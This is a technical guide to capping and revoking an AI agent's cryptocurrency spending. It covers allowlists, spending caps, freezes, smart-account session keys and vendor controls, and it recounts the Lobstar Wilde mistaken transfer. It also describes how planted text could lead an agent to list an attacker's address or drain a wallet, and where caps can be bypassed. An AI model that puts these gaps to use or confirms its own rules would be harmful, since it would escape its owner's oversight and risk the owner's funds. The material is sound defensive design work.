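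It is safer still if the agent never handles addresses for known recipients. Ripple has deprecated limits that match a raw address in favour of limits that refer to an address-book entry or a counterparty's identifier. The firm's agent could likewise request a payment to "contractor B", and the wallet software would fill in the address that the owner had verified.

### Paying sellers the agent has never met

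Some agents need to buy from whoever has the right data, so the owner cannot list those sellers in advance. Gong points out that a counterparty in traditional finance has to open an account and pass identity checks, while public blockchains let any software-controlled address trade without doing either. An unknown x402 seller may be a useful small business or an address that an attacker has just created.

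With a strict list, the agent must ask the owner and wait before paying a recipient that isn't on it. This keeps money from going to an attacker's new address, but it slows searches and gives the owner more work. The delay and extra work are modest for the firm, which expects about four new vendors a month, but would be prohibitive for a research agent that tries fifty sellers in an afternoon. Such an agent might settle for a worse source that was already on the list.

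A small separate budget lets the agent experiment. The firm could open a trial wallet, put 20 USDC in it each month, and let the agent pay any address up to 1 USDC at a time and 2 USDC a day. This would be an exception to the firm's rule that the owner confirms every first payment. You et al. found that the median payment in their Base sample was about half a cent and that 99% were below a dollar. The daily limit would cover around 360 purchases at that median price, but only two at the firm's own average of 67 cents.

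With this arrangement, the firm has to treat the 20 USDC as money it may lose every month. Only a limit on the total reduces that risk, since an attacker can get around a per-seller limit by creating more addresses. The trial wallet needs its own balance and rules so that a mistake in its looser policy cannot expose the main agent wallet.

Verified identities could allow larger purchases. Gong describes registries that give agents a lasting identity and a reputation others can look up, and cites ERC-8004, a proposed Ethereum standard for them. Mao and colleagues classed that standard as a draft with limited use in early 2026. Their survey describes it mainly as an interface through which agents spend tokens, so accounts of what the standard provides still differ in the specialist literature.

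An owner who relies on a registry has to trust whoever runs it and whoever supplies the evidence. An identity record can show that the same seller is behind two addresses, but a properly identified seller can still deliver poor goods or services. Reputation based on payment records can be manipulated, because a seller could buy from itself until it looked popular. Hodge had to filter self-payments out of the x402 data.

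Escrow addresses delivery more directly. Mao et al. describe ERC-8183, a draft standard from March 2026 in which a contract holds the buyer's money until an evaluator decides whether the work meets the terms. The evaluator may itself be an agent, and an attacker who controls it can release the money even if no work was done. Escrow also adds cost. You et al. estimated that settling through Coinbase's protocol, which supports refunds, costs about 0.14 cents, or a quarter of the median payment. That is too much for a half-cent lookup but negligible for a 50-dollar dataset.

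The strict list and the trial wallet together meet the firm's need. The agent uses the trial wallet to try unfamiliar sellers with money the firm can afford to lose, and the owner adds the useful ones to the strict list. A registry entry might help the owner judge a larger first purchase, but it should not let the agent skip the owner's approval.

### The firm's allowlist

The firm's data purchases and contractor payments take different forms, so they need different entries:

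```
AGENT WALLET: data payments
  network     Base
  contract    USDC on Base
  message     x402 payment authorisation
  from        the agent wallet
  to          a listed vendor's full address
  amount      at most 5 USDC
  expiry      at most 5 minutes ahead
  result      ALLOW, within the daily cap

TREASURY: contractor payments
  network     Base
  contract    USDC on Base
  function    transfer
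  to          the full address of contractor A, B or C
  result      HOLD for the owner

TRIAL WALLET: same as the agent wallet, except
  to          any address
  amount      at most 1 USDC, and 2 USDC a day

Anything else, from any wallet: REFUSE
```

Because a facilitator broadcasts the x402 payments, the agent wallet can reject every approval, swap and ordinary transfer without affecting the firm's purchases. It signs only one type of message, so it also rejects Permit and Permit2 messages. A looser rule such as "may sign messages for the USDC contract" would let the agent sign a Permit for the whole balance.

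The contractor entry protects the firm's money and keeps the owner from approving a fraudulent payment by mistake. If a forged invoice contains a look-alike address, the engine refuses the payment before it reaches the owner, who might have checked only the first and last characters. If the contractor really has changed address, the payment must wait until the owner updates the entry.

This list does not work for vendors that use a new address for every sale. The firm could buy from them through the trial wallet if the price is low enough, or ask them for a fixed address. Listing a wide range of addresses to accommodate one vendor would make the list useless.

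### Why the agent may suggest an entry but not add one

Only the owner can add a vendor to the allowlist or raise a cap, because both changes widen the agent's authority. If the agent could add vendors itself, text planted by an attacker could lead it to list the attacker's address and then pay it, and the payment would look like any other purchase.

The agent is still well placed to find candidates for the allowlist. A suggestion can include the seller's name, the network and full address, what the agent bought with the trial wallet and how useful the purchase was. It should have no effect on payments until the owner approves it. The agent should also record where it found the address, because the owner needs to confirm it through a source that an attacker does not control, which rules out a link from the same web page.

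Before it accepts each new address rule, Circle sends a one-time code to the email address that the agent's session uses. As with emailed login codes, the agent must not be able to read that mailbox, or it could confirm new rules itself.

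## Spending caps and how quickly a fault is stopped

An allowlist controls who receives the firm's money, but a manipulated agent could still buy useless records from a listed vendor all weekend. A fault here means any period in which the agent makes payments the owner would not want, whether through a mistake, an attack or a decision to exceed its task. Its cost depends on the spending caps and how long it lasts.

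### Caps on a payment, a period and a balance

A per-payment cap limits the damage from one request but not the total. At the firm's cap of 5 USDC, the agent could make twenty payments in seconds and reach the daily cap of 100 USDC.

A period cap limits total spending over a length of time. In a calendar period, the total resets to zero at a fixed time. PolicyLayer, which documents spending controls for agents, resets its daily limit at midnight and its hourly limit at the start of each UTC hour. A rolling window always ends at the present, so 40 USDC spent at 10:00 on Tuesday counts against a 24-hour cap until 10:00 on Wednesday. Kova's *SpendingLimitRule* describes this method, which requires a timestamped log of payments.

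Calendar periods are simpler to store, since the engine needs only one running total. But they let an agent spend 100 USDC at 23:59 and another 100 USDC at 00:01. Under a rolling cap, the agent would have to wait almost a day to spend the second 100 USDC.

A balance cap is the amount of money the owner keeps in the wallet. It works even if the policy engine fails or a thief copies the key, because no one can spend money that isn't there. Fireblocks advises customers to fund each agent's account with a working budget and top it up on a schedule. Its x402 agent can check that the account holds enough before signing a payment, but Fireblocks warns that this check is a convenience and not a spending limit.

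### The most a fault can cost

Let *C* be the cap, *W* the length of its window, *T* the length of the fault, and *B* the money available during the fault, including any top-ups.

For a rolling window, divide the fault into stretches of length *W*, the last of which may be shorter. Each stretch fits inside one window, so the agent can pay out at most *C* in it. The number of stretches is *T*/*W* rounded up to a whole number, written ceil(*T*/*W*). The agent also can't spend more than the wallet holds, which gives

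most it can pay out = min(*B*, *C* × ceil(*T*/*W*)).

A fault can start partway through a calendar period and end partway through another, so it can touch one more period than this. For calendar periods the bound is therefore

most it can pay out = min(*B*, *C* × (ceil(*T*/*W*) + 1)).

Suppose the firm's agent goes wrong at 18:00 on Friday, just after the owner leaves, and the owner stops it at 09:00 on Monday. The fault lasts 63 hours, or 2.625 days, which rounds up to 3. With a rolling cap of 100 USDC in any 24 hours, the agent can pay out at most 300 USDC, for example 100 USDC at 18:00 on each of the three evenings. With a calendar-day cap of the same amount, it can pay out 400 USDC, because Friday, Saturday, Sunday and Monday each have their own allowance.

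The time zone of the calendar cap also affects the bound. In Los Angeles in winter, 18:00 on Friday is already Saturday in UTC, so the same weekend would include only three UTC days and the bound would be 300 USDC.

These figures include any genuine purchases the agent makes during the fault, so the actual loss may be smaller. They also assume all payments count towards one total. If the firm spread its 1,000 USDC over three blockchains and gave each its own rolling cap of 100 USDC a day, the bound would be 900 USDC. With calendar caps it would be 1,200 USDC, more than the firm holds, so only the balance would limit the loss. Separate caps for several agents add up in the same way.

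A smaller balance can protect the firm better than a lower cap. The agent spends about 40 USDC a day, so the owner could top the wallet up to 280 USDC every Monday morning. By Friday evening about 105 USDC would remain, and a weekend fault could cost no more than that. In a busier week, however, the agent would run out of money before Monday. The owner should check the past week's payments before each top-up, because a top-up during an unnoticed fault increases *B*.

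### Shorter and longer windows

With only a daily cap, a fault can cost up to 100 USDC whether the owner stops it after two hours or twenty, because the agent can spend the whole cap in the first minute. A fast response helps more if the firm adds a cap with a shorter window. The agent normally spends about 1.70 USDC an hour, so a rolling cap of 10 USDC an hour leaves room for busy periods and limits the cost of a two-hour fault to 20 USDC.

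A weekly cap limits the loss from longer faults. Suppose the firm adds a rolling cap of 350 USDC a week, a quarter above its normal spending of 280 USDC. By Friday evening, the agent has spent 280 USDC on ordinary purchases in the previous seven days, which leaves 70 USDC. Over the next 63 hours, about 105 USDC of those purchases drop out of the seven-day window, which frees the same amount. The agent can pay out at most about 175 USDC over the weekend, compared with 300 USDC under the daily cap alone.

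### What the bound leaves out

The bound holds only if the engine counts every outgoing payment at its full value. Off-chain signatures are the most important gap for the firm, because an engine that counts only on-chain transactions would miss all of the firm's x402 purchases, and the bound would rise to the whole 1,000 USDC.

Old token approvals cause a similar problem. If the engine counted a 100 USDC approval against Thursday's cap, the spender could still collect the money on Saturday, and the agent could spend another 100 USDC that day under Saturday's cap. The owner should add all outstanding approvals to the bound, up to the balance.

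To apply a cap in dollars, the engine also needs a price for whatever leaves the wallet. It can count one USDC as one dollar, but the last price of a rarely traded token may be far from what anyone would pay for a large amount. An attacker could push the price down just before a transfer so that the transfer uses up little of the cap. The engine can refuse tokens without a reliable price, or the owner can cap the amount of each token instead of its dollar value. In kova's toolkit, a limit on SOL does not affect payments in USDC, so an owner who caps only one token needs another rule to restrict the rest.

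An agent can also stay within its cap and still trade at a ruinous price. For example, a $100 cap would allow it to sell $3,000 worth of ETH for $10 if the engine valued the order at the agent's asking price. The engine should instead value the ETH leaving the wallet at an independent price.

When an agent trades derivatives, a cap on orders limits the size of its position but not its possible loss, even if the wallet values each order correctly. An agent that shorts 100 dollars' worth of a token will lose 200 dollars if the price triples, unless the exchange closes the position first. The collateral in the account is a better guide to the possible loss than the cap.

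### What Circle, MetaMask and Coinbase count

Vendors use similar words for limits that count different things. The Circle and Coinbase columns below are based on each company's documentation as of 1 December 2026.

| | Circle agent wallet | MetaMask's *Outflow policy* | Coinbase for Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Window | Rolling day, week and month | Rolling 24 hours | Rolling 24 hours |
| What counts | USDC and EURC transfers and approvals | Dollar value of transfers, swaps and deposits | Dollar value of orders |
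| Known gaps | Other tokens, use of existing approvals | Signed messages such as Permit2 | x402 payments, closing positions, conversions |
| Request over the limit | Refused | Waits for the owner | Refused |
| Value unknown | Other tokens do not count | Relies on allowlists | Refused |
| Owner sets no limit | 100 USDC a month | Asks for a limit at the first transaction | No cap |

Circle's default limit of 100 USDC a month would stop the firm's agent after two and a half days of normal purchases. It is still a good default, because an owner who forgets to set a limit can lose only a small amount. If the owner removes a custom limit, the default applies again.

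Circle counts an approval at its full amount when the agent submits it and does not count the later withdrawal, so a swap counts once and an unlimited approval would exceed any cap. Circle describes its limits as covering transfers and approvals, but its command-line tool can also sign typed messages. The firm should therefore test whether x402 signatures reduce the remaining budget before it relies on this cap. The same tool can import a local wallet from a private key, and Circle warns that its spending policies do not apply to such wallets.

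In October 2026, Circle's instructions described limits only on USDC, and their example set them for one blockchain. Circle now recommends a global limit across all the Ethereum-compatible networks it supports, which avoids the 900 USDC problem. If a global limit and a limit for one network both apply, the stricter one governs. An owner who followed the October instructions should check that a global limit exists.

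MetaMask counts each swap as outflow, even though the money stays in the wallet. If an agent exchanges 10 USDC for ETH and later exchanges the ETH for DAI, another dollar stablecoin, MetaMask records 20 dollars of outflow. This total measures trading activity more than loss. The limit is still a valid upper bound on loss, but an active trader reaches it sooner, and the owner may respond by raising it too far.

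MetaMask's exclusion of signatures matters more for the firm. MetaMask names Permit2 only as an example, so its wording suggests that x402 signatures do not count toward the outflow limit either. If they don't, the firm could spend its whole balance on x402 purchases without reaching the limit. MetaMask also adds a transaction to the total only after it is successfully submitted. Unless MetaMask reserves the amount earlier, parallel requests could together exceed the limit, so the owner should test this as well.

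MetaMask's *Trading modes* explains that the outflow limit applies only in Guard Mode, the recommended setting. The alternative, Beast Mode, has no outflow limit and no allowlists, although MetaMask still asks the owner about transactions it considers malicious or risky. Switching to Beast Mode prompts for confirmation, so if the agent can answer that prompt, it can remove the outflow limit.

Coinbase's 24-hour limit covers the combined value of all orders. Coinbase estimates each order's value at submission and excludes fees, so a market order, which executes at the best available price, can cost more than the estimate. When buying, the agent can avoid this by specifying how much money to spend. A trading limit of 0 pauses all the agent's orders but doesn't appear to stop x402 payments, which have separate limits.

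Those payments cannot exceed 5 USDC each and can go only to data providers that Coinbase has selected. The agent can lower the maximum for a single request. Coinbase says further account controls may apply, but its guide doesn't include a daily limit. The payments come from the customer's retail USDC balance, so a customer who isolates the agent in a separate portfolio should check whether that isolation covers these payments.

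Coinbase's auto-stop responds to losses instead of trading volume. The customer sets a percentage, such as 5%, and the agent stops trading if the portfolio falls by more than that, The Paypers reports. The order that causes the loss still goes through, so the cap on each order complements auto-stop by limiting how far one bad trade can overshoot the threshold. Open positions can keep losing money after the stop, and an ordinary market fall can also trigger it.

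### Lobstar Wilde's 52 million tokens

In February 2026 an agent called Lobstar Wilde gave a stranger tokens worth about $450,000 on paper. In *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, its maker, pashpashpash, attributes the transfer to lost memory and reports no sign of an attack.

He had given the agent $50,000, a Twitter account and access to trading. A stranger created a token in the agent's name and sent 5% of the supply to the agent's wallet. The agent began regularly buying a few hundred dollars' worth of the token and sending it to people who asked for money on Twitter.

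Then the agent's session crashed because a tool name in its conversation exceeded a limit of 200 characters. The software was meant to save important facts before it compressed a long conversation, but the crash prevented this. The maker started a new session and told the agent to read its old conversations. The agent resumed its habit of giving tokens away but did not relearn that it already owned 5% of the supply.

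A stranger soon asked for 4 SOL, about $320, for an uncle's medical treatment. The agent bought about $300 of the token and checked its balance only afterwards. It mistook all 52 million tokens in the wallet for the new purchase and sent them to the stranger.

Another possible explanation is that the agent misplaced the decimal point. The maker's explanation fits better with his report that the agent sent every token it had, since a decimal error would match the full balance only by coincidence. But he relied on the agent's records and his own reconstruction, so an error in the amount is still possible.

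Nobody could have sold the tokens for the full $450,000, because selling 5% of a small token's supply pushes its price down. The recipient reportedly received far less. The maker also had not paid for the tokens. Publicity about the mistake brought in more trading fees, and by the end of the day the wallet held over $300,000.

Either a $500 cap per payment or a $1,000 daily cap would have stopped the transfer if the engine had put even a rough dollar value on the tokens. A valuation one hundred times too low would still have been $4,500. A limit of 100,000 tokens per payment would have worked without any price.

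Caps on other currencies would not have stopped the transfer. Circle's engine, for example, counts only USDC and EURC, so it would have recorded no spending. MetaMask's outflow limit would have sent the request to the owner if it could value the token. Coinbase for Agents would have prevented the transfer because it gives the agent no tool for sending tokens to an outside address.

The balance cap failed because the owner did not control all the deposits. He chose to risk $50,000, but other people sent the wallet tokens worth much more on paper. An owner can prevent this by moving unexpected deposits out of the agent's wallet, or by having the engine refuse to send any token without its own cap.

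### Alerts and automatic freezes

No alert could have stopped Lobstar Wilde's transfer, because the fault was a single payment. A fault of many payments lasts as long as the owner takes to notice it, decide what to do and act. The firm's weekend fault lasts 63 hours mostly because nobody is watching.

Cilantro's *Spending Limits Module* gives an example in which the owner receives an alert when spending reaches 80% of the daily limit. For the firm, this would be 80 USDC, or twice what it normally spends in a day. If the owner saw the alert on Friday evening and froze the wallet, the fault could cost at most 100 USDC instead of 300. The policy engine should send the alert to a device or mailbox that the agent cannot use, or an attacker could have the agent delete it.

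Cilantro also offers an automatic pause, which freezes the wallet until the owner lifts it, whereas an ordinary cap allows more spending as time passes. If the firm's engine froze the wallet as soon as the rolling daily total reached 80 USDC, an attacker who spent quickly would get less than 85 USDC, because the last payment could be at most 5 USDC.

An attacker could stay just below 80 USDC in every 24 hours and take almost 240 USDC over the weekend. The firm can reduce this loss with the weekly cap and with alerts based on other signs, such as repeated refusals, purchases at unusual hours or several purchases of the same record. These signs are less certain than a spending total, so alerting the owner may be better than freezing the wallet every time.

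A freeze can block legitimate purchases when nothing is wrong. If a busy Friday triggered one, the agent would miss about 157 purchases by Monday morning. The firm can compare the threshold with several months of daily totals before it turns on the automatic freeze.

### Revoking the agent's access

A freeze stops the policy engine from approving new payments, but other ways to take money may remain. The owner should close them in this order:

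1. **Revoke the credential.** While it works, the agent or a thief can create new approvals and transactions faster than the owner can cancel them. The owner has to revoke it with the provider. Circle's logout command deletes the credential from the local machine but does not cancel the session or its tokens. Coinbase likewise distinguishes deleting local credentials or clearing a chat from revoking access, which the customer does in the account's security settings. For its command-line tool, the customer deletes the API key in the developer portal.
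2. **Revoke any session key.** This is a secondary key that a wallet governed by contract code accepts for limited actions and a limited time. Its holder may be able to use it without the provider's servers, so revoking the credential may not disable it.
3. **Set token approvals to zero.** A freeze does not stop the addresses that hold approvals, so it must leave the owner a way to sign these revocations.
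4. **Cancel pending transactions.** These are transactions that the wallet has sent but the network has not yet confirmed. On Ethereum, a wallet normally cancels one by sending a replacement with the same sequence number and a higher fee. Circle's command-line tool has a command for this.

If a large transaction is pending, one person can try to cancel it while another revokes the credential. On a fast network, they may have only seconds. The firm's x402 signatures expire within five minutes, so the owner can usually let unsubmitted ones lapse. On an exchange, the owner can cancel open orders instead, and Coinbase's spending limits never block cancellations.

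Separate credentials make the first step less disruptive. In Fireblocks' recommended setup, each agent has its own account and API user, so the owner can cut off one agent while the others keep working. None of these steps is enough if a thief may have copied the private key.

The owner should practise the procedure and time it. A drill might show that only one employee knows the login to the security settings, or that the wallet cannot pay the network fees needed to revoke approvals.

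### Who bears the remaining loss

Coinbase's guide to Coinbase for Agents makes customers solely responsible for reviewing and authorising what their agents do. A Coinbase user agreement archived by ConductAtlas on 1 October 2026 limits the company's liability to the value of the assets in the customer's wallet at the time of the event. This clause limits the size of a successful claim but does not promise that Coinbase will repay that amount. Local law may affect whether Coinbase can enforce the limit.

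MetaMask says that transactions through Agent Wallet that it considers safe are "guaranteed against loss up to $10,000/month". The guarantee depends on the terms of Transaction Shield, a subscription that costs $9.99 a month or $99 a year.

The *MetaMask Transaction Shield Limited Supplemental Terms of Use* (2025), from Consensys, the company behind MetaMask, limits cover to 100 transactions a month. The cover pays when MetaMask's checks marked a transaction as covered but missed the risk that caused the loss. The terms exclude compromised keys, hacked protocols and "purely economic" losses, meaning cases where the transaction worked as expected but turned out badly. Customers must claim within 21 days, and Consensys states that the product is not insurance.

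MetaMask's help page *How to protect your transactions with Transaction Shield* also excludes from cover payments from one person to another and losses from signatures submitted more than five minutes after signing. It limits cover to MetaMask's browser extension, while Agent Wallet is a command-line tool. The two descriptions conflict, so an owner should ask MetaMask for written confirmation before relying on the guarantee.

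The firm would gain little from the subscription. The cover would apply to at most 100 of its roughly 1,800 monthly payments. If text on a web page led its agent to buy useless records, MetaMask could reasonably call the result an economic loss and refuse the claim. A claim for Lobstar Wilde's gift would probably fail for the same reason, and also because the gift was a transfer to another person. The cover is better suited to an agent that trades through unfamiliar contracts, where MetaMask's scanner might wrongly classify a malicious contract as safe.

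Payment law does not clearly fill the gap. In the United States, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act gives consumers rights when someone makes an unauthorised transfer from their account. In a complaint included in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Joint Appendix Volume I* (2023), customers alleged that Coinbase is a "financial institution" under the Act and had failed to investigate such transfers properly and in time. The Court did not rule on those allegations. It decided only whether the lawsuit had to pause during an appeal about arbitration.

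Even if the Act covers crypto accounts, it protects only consumers, so the firm could not use it for a business wallet. A consumer would still have to show that the payment was unauthorised. That term generally excludes transfers made by someone the consumer gave the means of access to, until the consumer tells the institution that this person no longer has permission. It is unsettled how the exclusion applies when a stranger manipulates an agent that the consumer connected.

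## Limits enforced by the blockchain account itself

Apart from the wallet's balance, all the firm's limits depend on a program that runs before a payment is signed, such as its own policy engine or a provider's server. An intruder who takes over that program could send the whole 1,000 USDC in one payment, because the USDC contract checks only that the signature is valid.

A smart account moves some of the checks onto the blockchain, because it is a smart contract that holds the money and runs its own code to check each payment before making it. The owner keeps a main key, which can change the rules, and gives the agent a session key, which the account accepts only for limited actions and a limited time. A thief who copies the session key from the agent's machine or a provider's server is still bound by those limits. This protection fails if the thief can also get the main key, so the owner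 should not leave that key with the provider.

### One payment signed with a session key

Ethereum's *ERC-4337*, a standard for smart accounts, lets a contract define which signatures it accepts and what each one permits. This approach is called account abstraction.

Suppose the firm's 1,000 USDC is in a smart account on Base. The agent has spent 31.20 USDC today using the session key and is about to buy a company record for 0.50 USDC.

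1. **Request.** The wallet software writes a UserOperation, a structured request that names the account, the call to make, the fee limits and a number that prevents reuse. The session key signs a hash of the request. The hash also covers the blockchain and the EntryPoint, a shared contract that processes these requests, so nobody can replay the signature on another chain.
2. **Bundling.** A bundler, a service that submits UserOperations to the network, simulates the validation step and drops the request if it fails. Otherwise it puts the request into an ordinary transaction addressed to the EntryPoint. The bundler can delay the payment but cannot change the recipient or the amount, because the signature covers both.
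3. **Validation.** The EntryPoint checks the request's number and calls the smart account, which checks that the signature belongs to a current session key. The account returns the key's expiry time, and the EntryPoint rejects the request if that time has passed.
4. **Rule check.** The EntryPoint calls the account a second time to carry out the payment. The account compares the token, function, recipient and amount with the session key's permission.
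5. **Counter update and execution.** The account raises the day's total to 31.70 USDC and calls the USDC contract, which transfers 0.50 USDC to the vendor. The EntryPoint then pays the bundler's fee from the account's deposit.

Steps 4 and 5 could look like this inside the account:

```
pay(key, call):
    p = permissions[key]                    none: REVERT
    if call.contract is not USDC:           REVERT
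    if call.function is not transfer:       REVERT
    if call.recipient not in p.recipients:  REVERT
    if call.amount > 20 USDC:               REVERT
    if a new daily period has begun:        p.spent = 0
    if p.spent + call.amount > 100 USDC:    REVERT
    p.spent = p.spent + call.amount
    USDC.transfer(recipient, amount)        on failure: REVERT
```

Reverting undoes everything the call has changed, so if the USDC transfer fails, the day's total goes back to 31.20 USDC. The account updates the total before the transfer so that no contract it calls can start a second payment while the old total is still in place.

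### Gaps around the counter

The network executes payments one after another, which prevents the race between parallel requests that a server-side engine has to guard against. If the agent has spent 95 USDC of a 100 USDC limit and submits twenty payments of 5 USDC, the first succeeds and the other nineteen revert.

This works only if the account checks the total during execution. The EntryPoint validates every request in a bundle before it executes any. If the account compared the total with the cap only during validation, all twenty requests would pass because the total would still be 95 USDC. Bundlers normally accept only one request per account in a bundle, but an attacker can submit a bundle without going through one.

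The account can also lose money through network fees, because a cap on USDC does not limit the ETH it spends on them. The agent's software chooses the fee limits, and whoever submits the bundle names the address that collects the fees. An attacker with the session key could therefore submit requests with excessive fees and collect the account's ETH. The owner can keep very little ETH in the account or have the account reject high fees. A paymaster, a contract that pays fees for other accounts, also protects the account's ETH, but it needs its own fee limit.

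The session key must not be able to call functions that change the account's own settings. The account should reject these calls and calls to any other function that the permission does not name, including token approvals.

Revoking the session key also requires a request to the account. Bundlers usually hold only one pending request per account, so an attacker might delay the revocation by keeping another request pending. The owner should know how to send a revocation directly to the EntryPoint.

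### The firm's rule as a permission

Ethereum's *ERC-7715*, a draft standard, provides a common format in which software can request a permission and a wallet can grant it. In that format, with an invented permission type, the firm's rule looks like this:

```
chainId       0x2105                          Base
from          the firm's smart account
to            the session key's address
permission
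  type        erc20-vendor-payments           invented name
  isAdjustmentAllowed   false
  data
    token           the USDC contract on Base
    recipients      the listed vendors' full addresses
    maxPerPayment   20000000                  20 USDC
    maxPerPeriod    100000000                 100 USDC
    period          86400 seconds             1 day
    periodStart     12:00 in the firm's time zone
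rules
  expiry      30 days after the grant
```

The firm's policy engine still blocks payments above 5 USDC. The contract's limit is higher, at 20 USDC, so the owner can allow a slightly larger purchase through the engine without changing the contract.

The daily total resets at a fixed time because a rolling window would require a payment log, which would be expensive to store on the blockchain. If the reset is at noon instead of midnight, the firm's weekend fault spans three daily periods instead of four and can cost at most 300 USDC.

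The firm may not find a wallet that supports the whole rule. ERC-7715 defines only the expiry rule and leaves other types to later standards and to wallets. Software can query a wallet for the permissions it supports. In the standard's example, the wallet can apply an expiry date to ETH allowances but not to allowances of tokens such as USDC.

The wallet can also grant terms that differ from those requested. In another of the standard's examples, it grants an allowance 65,536 times as large as the one requested. The example only illustrates the format, but it is a good reason for the owner to read back the granted values before funding the account.

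MetaMask offers ERC-7715 to websites under the name Advanced Permissions, according to its *Wallet Client actions reference*. TokenPocket's *Request Execution Permissions* describes a similar feature for websites and agents, which takes effect once the user confirms it in the wallet. ERC-7715 does not specify how a wallet must enforce the permissions it grants, so the firm also has to know which contract will check them.

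### Delegations that the agent redeems

One way to enforce such limits is with a Delegation Manager, a contract that checks whether someone may act for an account and then calls the account. Ethereum's *ERC-7710* standardises how to use one and names AI agents among the intended users.

The owner signs a delegation, a message stating what the agent may do, and gives it to the agent. To pay a vendor, the agent sends the Delegation Manager the delegation and the proposed payment. According to Dynamic, a wallet software provider, the manager checks the owner's signature on the blockchain. The manager then checks the delegation's conditions and has the smart account make the payment.

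The agent can send this request from an ordinary account and pay the network fee from there. An attacker could then waste only the small amount of ETH in that account, which avoids the fee problem described above.

Signing a delegation costs nothing. Deleting the owner's copy does not cancel it, because the agent has a copy too, so the owner has to revoke it through the Delegation Manager or wait for it to expire. ERC-7710 lets each manager define its own format for conditions, so two wallets may apply a limit of "100 USDC a day" differently.

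In MetaMask's version, the owner sets an amount, a period and a start date, and the allowance resets at the start of each period. MetaMask's *Use spending limit scopes* gives the example of 10 USDC a day. To enforce the firm's rule, the owner would have to combine this allowance with conditions on the recipient and the size of each payment.

Dynamic's software can also create delegations with no restrictions, which Dynamic advises using only in trusted contexts, such as "agent wallets you control". An owner should not follow that example, because text planted in the agent's input could still lead it to empty the account.

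### Safe's allowance module

Safe is a smart account that many organisations use to require several people's signatures on a transaction. Its owners can attach modules, which are contracts that can act for the account without those signatures. The allowance module lets a named address spend a limited amount this way.

In Safe's *AI agent with a spending limit for a treasury*, the owners enable the module, register the agent's address, and set a token, an amount and the time after which the allowance resets. When the agent signs a transfer, the module checks the remaining allowance before the Safe pays.

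This enforces the firm's limit of 100 USDC a day but not the rest of its rule. The function that sets the allowance has no input for permitted recipients, a maximum payment or an expiry date. The caller specifies the recipient of each transfer. Powers, whose contracts can act as the spender, also describes this. An attacker with the agent's key could therefore send 100 USDC a day to any address.

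The example code in Safe's guide sets an allowance of 1 USDC a day, but the text below it gives the amount as 10 USDC, so an owner who copies the code should check the allowance stored in the contract. The example also sends the money to the agent's own address, where the allowance no longer restricts it.

Candide, which develops tools for smart accounts, says version 1.0.0 of the module lets one agent address make at most 65,534 transfers of a given token from a Safe. At 60 purchases a day, the firm would reach that limit after almost three years and would have to register a new address.

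### The Zodiac Roles module

The Zodiac Roles module can express more of the firm's rule. The owners of a Safe define a role and give it to the agent's address. The role lists the contracts and functions the agent may call and can restrict arguments such as the recipient of a USDC transfer. It can also include an allowance that refills over time.

A more detailed role is easier to get wrong, so the owner should test it with a forbidden recipient as well as a permitted one.

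Gnosis Pay, a payment service built on Safe, gives each customer's account a Roles module and a Delay module. Gnosis Pay's *About GP Safe* explains that the modules provide spending limits, delegated spending and time delays. The firm would do better to delay changes to the rules than to delay vendor payments. If an intruder requested a higher cap, the owner would have time to cancel the change, while ordinary purchases would go through at once.

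### EIP-7702 leaves the original key in charge

An owner who switches to a smart account normally has to move the money to a new address. *EIP-7702* (Buterin, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to add contract code to an ordinary account at its existing address. The holder of the account's key signs an authorisation that names a contract, and the network stores a pointer to that contract in the account. The pointer stays there until the key holder changes or removes it.

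The account can then accept session keys. Buterin and colleagues give the example of a secondary key that may spend up to 1% of the balance each day. But the original key can still sign ordinary transactions, which skip the contract's rules, and it can point the account to different code. According to Ethereum's developer guidance, adding Safe's code to an account this way does not make it a true multi-signature account, because one key can still bypass the other signers.

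EIP-7702 therefore limits a thief who steals the session key but not one who has the original key. If the firm's agent has ever been able to read the original key, the firm should create a new smart account and move the money there. If the key has always been on the owner's hardware wallet, adding code to the existing account is reasonable.

*EIP-7851* (Guo and Consigny, 2024), a draft proposal, would let the account's code permanently disable the original key. The key could no longer sign transactions, but contracts that check signatures themselves could still accept its signatures. These include token contracts with permit functions, which grant token approvals.

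Adding the pointer does not set the contract's initial values, so an observer might send the setup request before the owner does and register their own key as the owner. Well-designed code prevents this by requiring the original key to sign the initial settings.

### ERC-8004 does not limit spending

Ethereum's *ERC-8004* defines registries for agents' identities, feedback about them and checks of their work, and it leaves payments out of its scope. An agent's entry can list a wallet address, but the registry does not restrict what that wallet pays. In their survey, Mao and colleagues credit the standard with spending limits and a way to revoke an agent's authority, but the standard's text contains neither. Its revocation function withdraws feedback.

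### A spending limit on Solana

On Solana, programs keep their data in separate accounts, and a spending limit can be stored as one of these accounts. Zarpay's *Spending Limits* describes this design for a vault that normally needs several people's approval. The limit records an amount, a period, the keys that may spend and the permitted destinations. Whoever holds those keys can spend up to the amount without the other signers' approval, while larger payments still need the usual approval.

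Unlike Safe's allowance module, this design specifies recipients as part of the basic limit. The limit can reset daily, weekly or monthly, and the design also offers a one-time limit that never resets. A one-time limit suits a project with a fixed budget, because the agent cannot spend more by waiting.

A lifetime cap would also help the firm. Under the 30-day permission, the account could pay out 3,000 USDC if the owner kept refilling it without noticing a fault. The agent normally needs about 1,200 USDC over that period, so a cap near that figure would more than halve the possible loss.

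### Why x402 payments need another arrangement

When the agent uses the session key for its usual x402 purchases, the account cannot add them to the day's total. These purchases rely on off-chain messages, which can come from a smart account because the USDC contract can call the account's code to check the signature. That call is read-only, so the account can check the payment and refuse it, but it cannot record the amount.

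If its session key can sign such messages, the agent could therefore bypass the daily cap. It might sign fifty payments of 20 USDC in a minute and spend the whole 1,000 USDC. The account should reject off-chain signatures from the session key, and the agent should pay by ordinary transfer wherever a vendor accepts one.

For the other vendors, the firm can keep the 1,000 USDC in the smart account as a reserve and set up a separate payment address for x402. The payment address's key stays behind the policy engine, and the session key's permission allows transfers only to that address. Whenever the payment address runs out, the wallet software moves another 20 USDC to it, which happens twice a day at normal spending.

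If an intruder took over the policy engine and both keys on Friday evening, they could take at most 320 USDC by Monday morning, instead of 1,000. That is the 20 USDC at the payment address plus three daily allowances of 100 USDC. However, the intruder could send the money anywhere, because the blockchain no longer checks the vendors and only the policy engine holds the vendor list.

### On-chain and server-side limits compared

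| | Limit in the smart account | Limit on a server |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the owner must trust | The contracts' developers, and anyone who can replace the code | Whoever runs the server, and the security of its logins |
| Dollar values | Needs an on-chain price feed | Can use any price source |
| Totals across chains | Counts payments on its own chain only | Can count payments on every chain |
| Cost | A network fee for each payment and most changes | No extra network fee |
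| Speed of change | After the owners sign and the network confirms | Usually at once |
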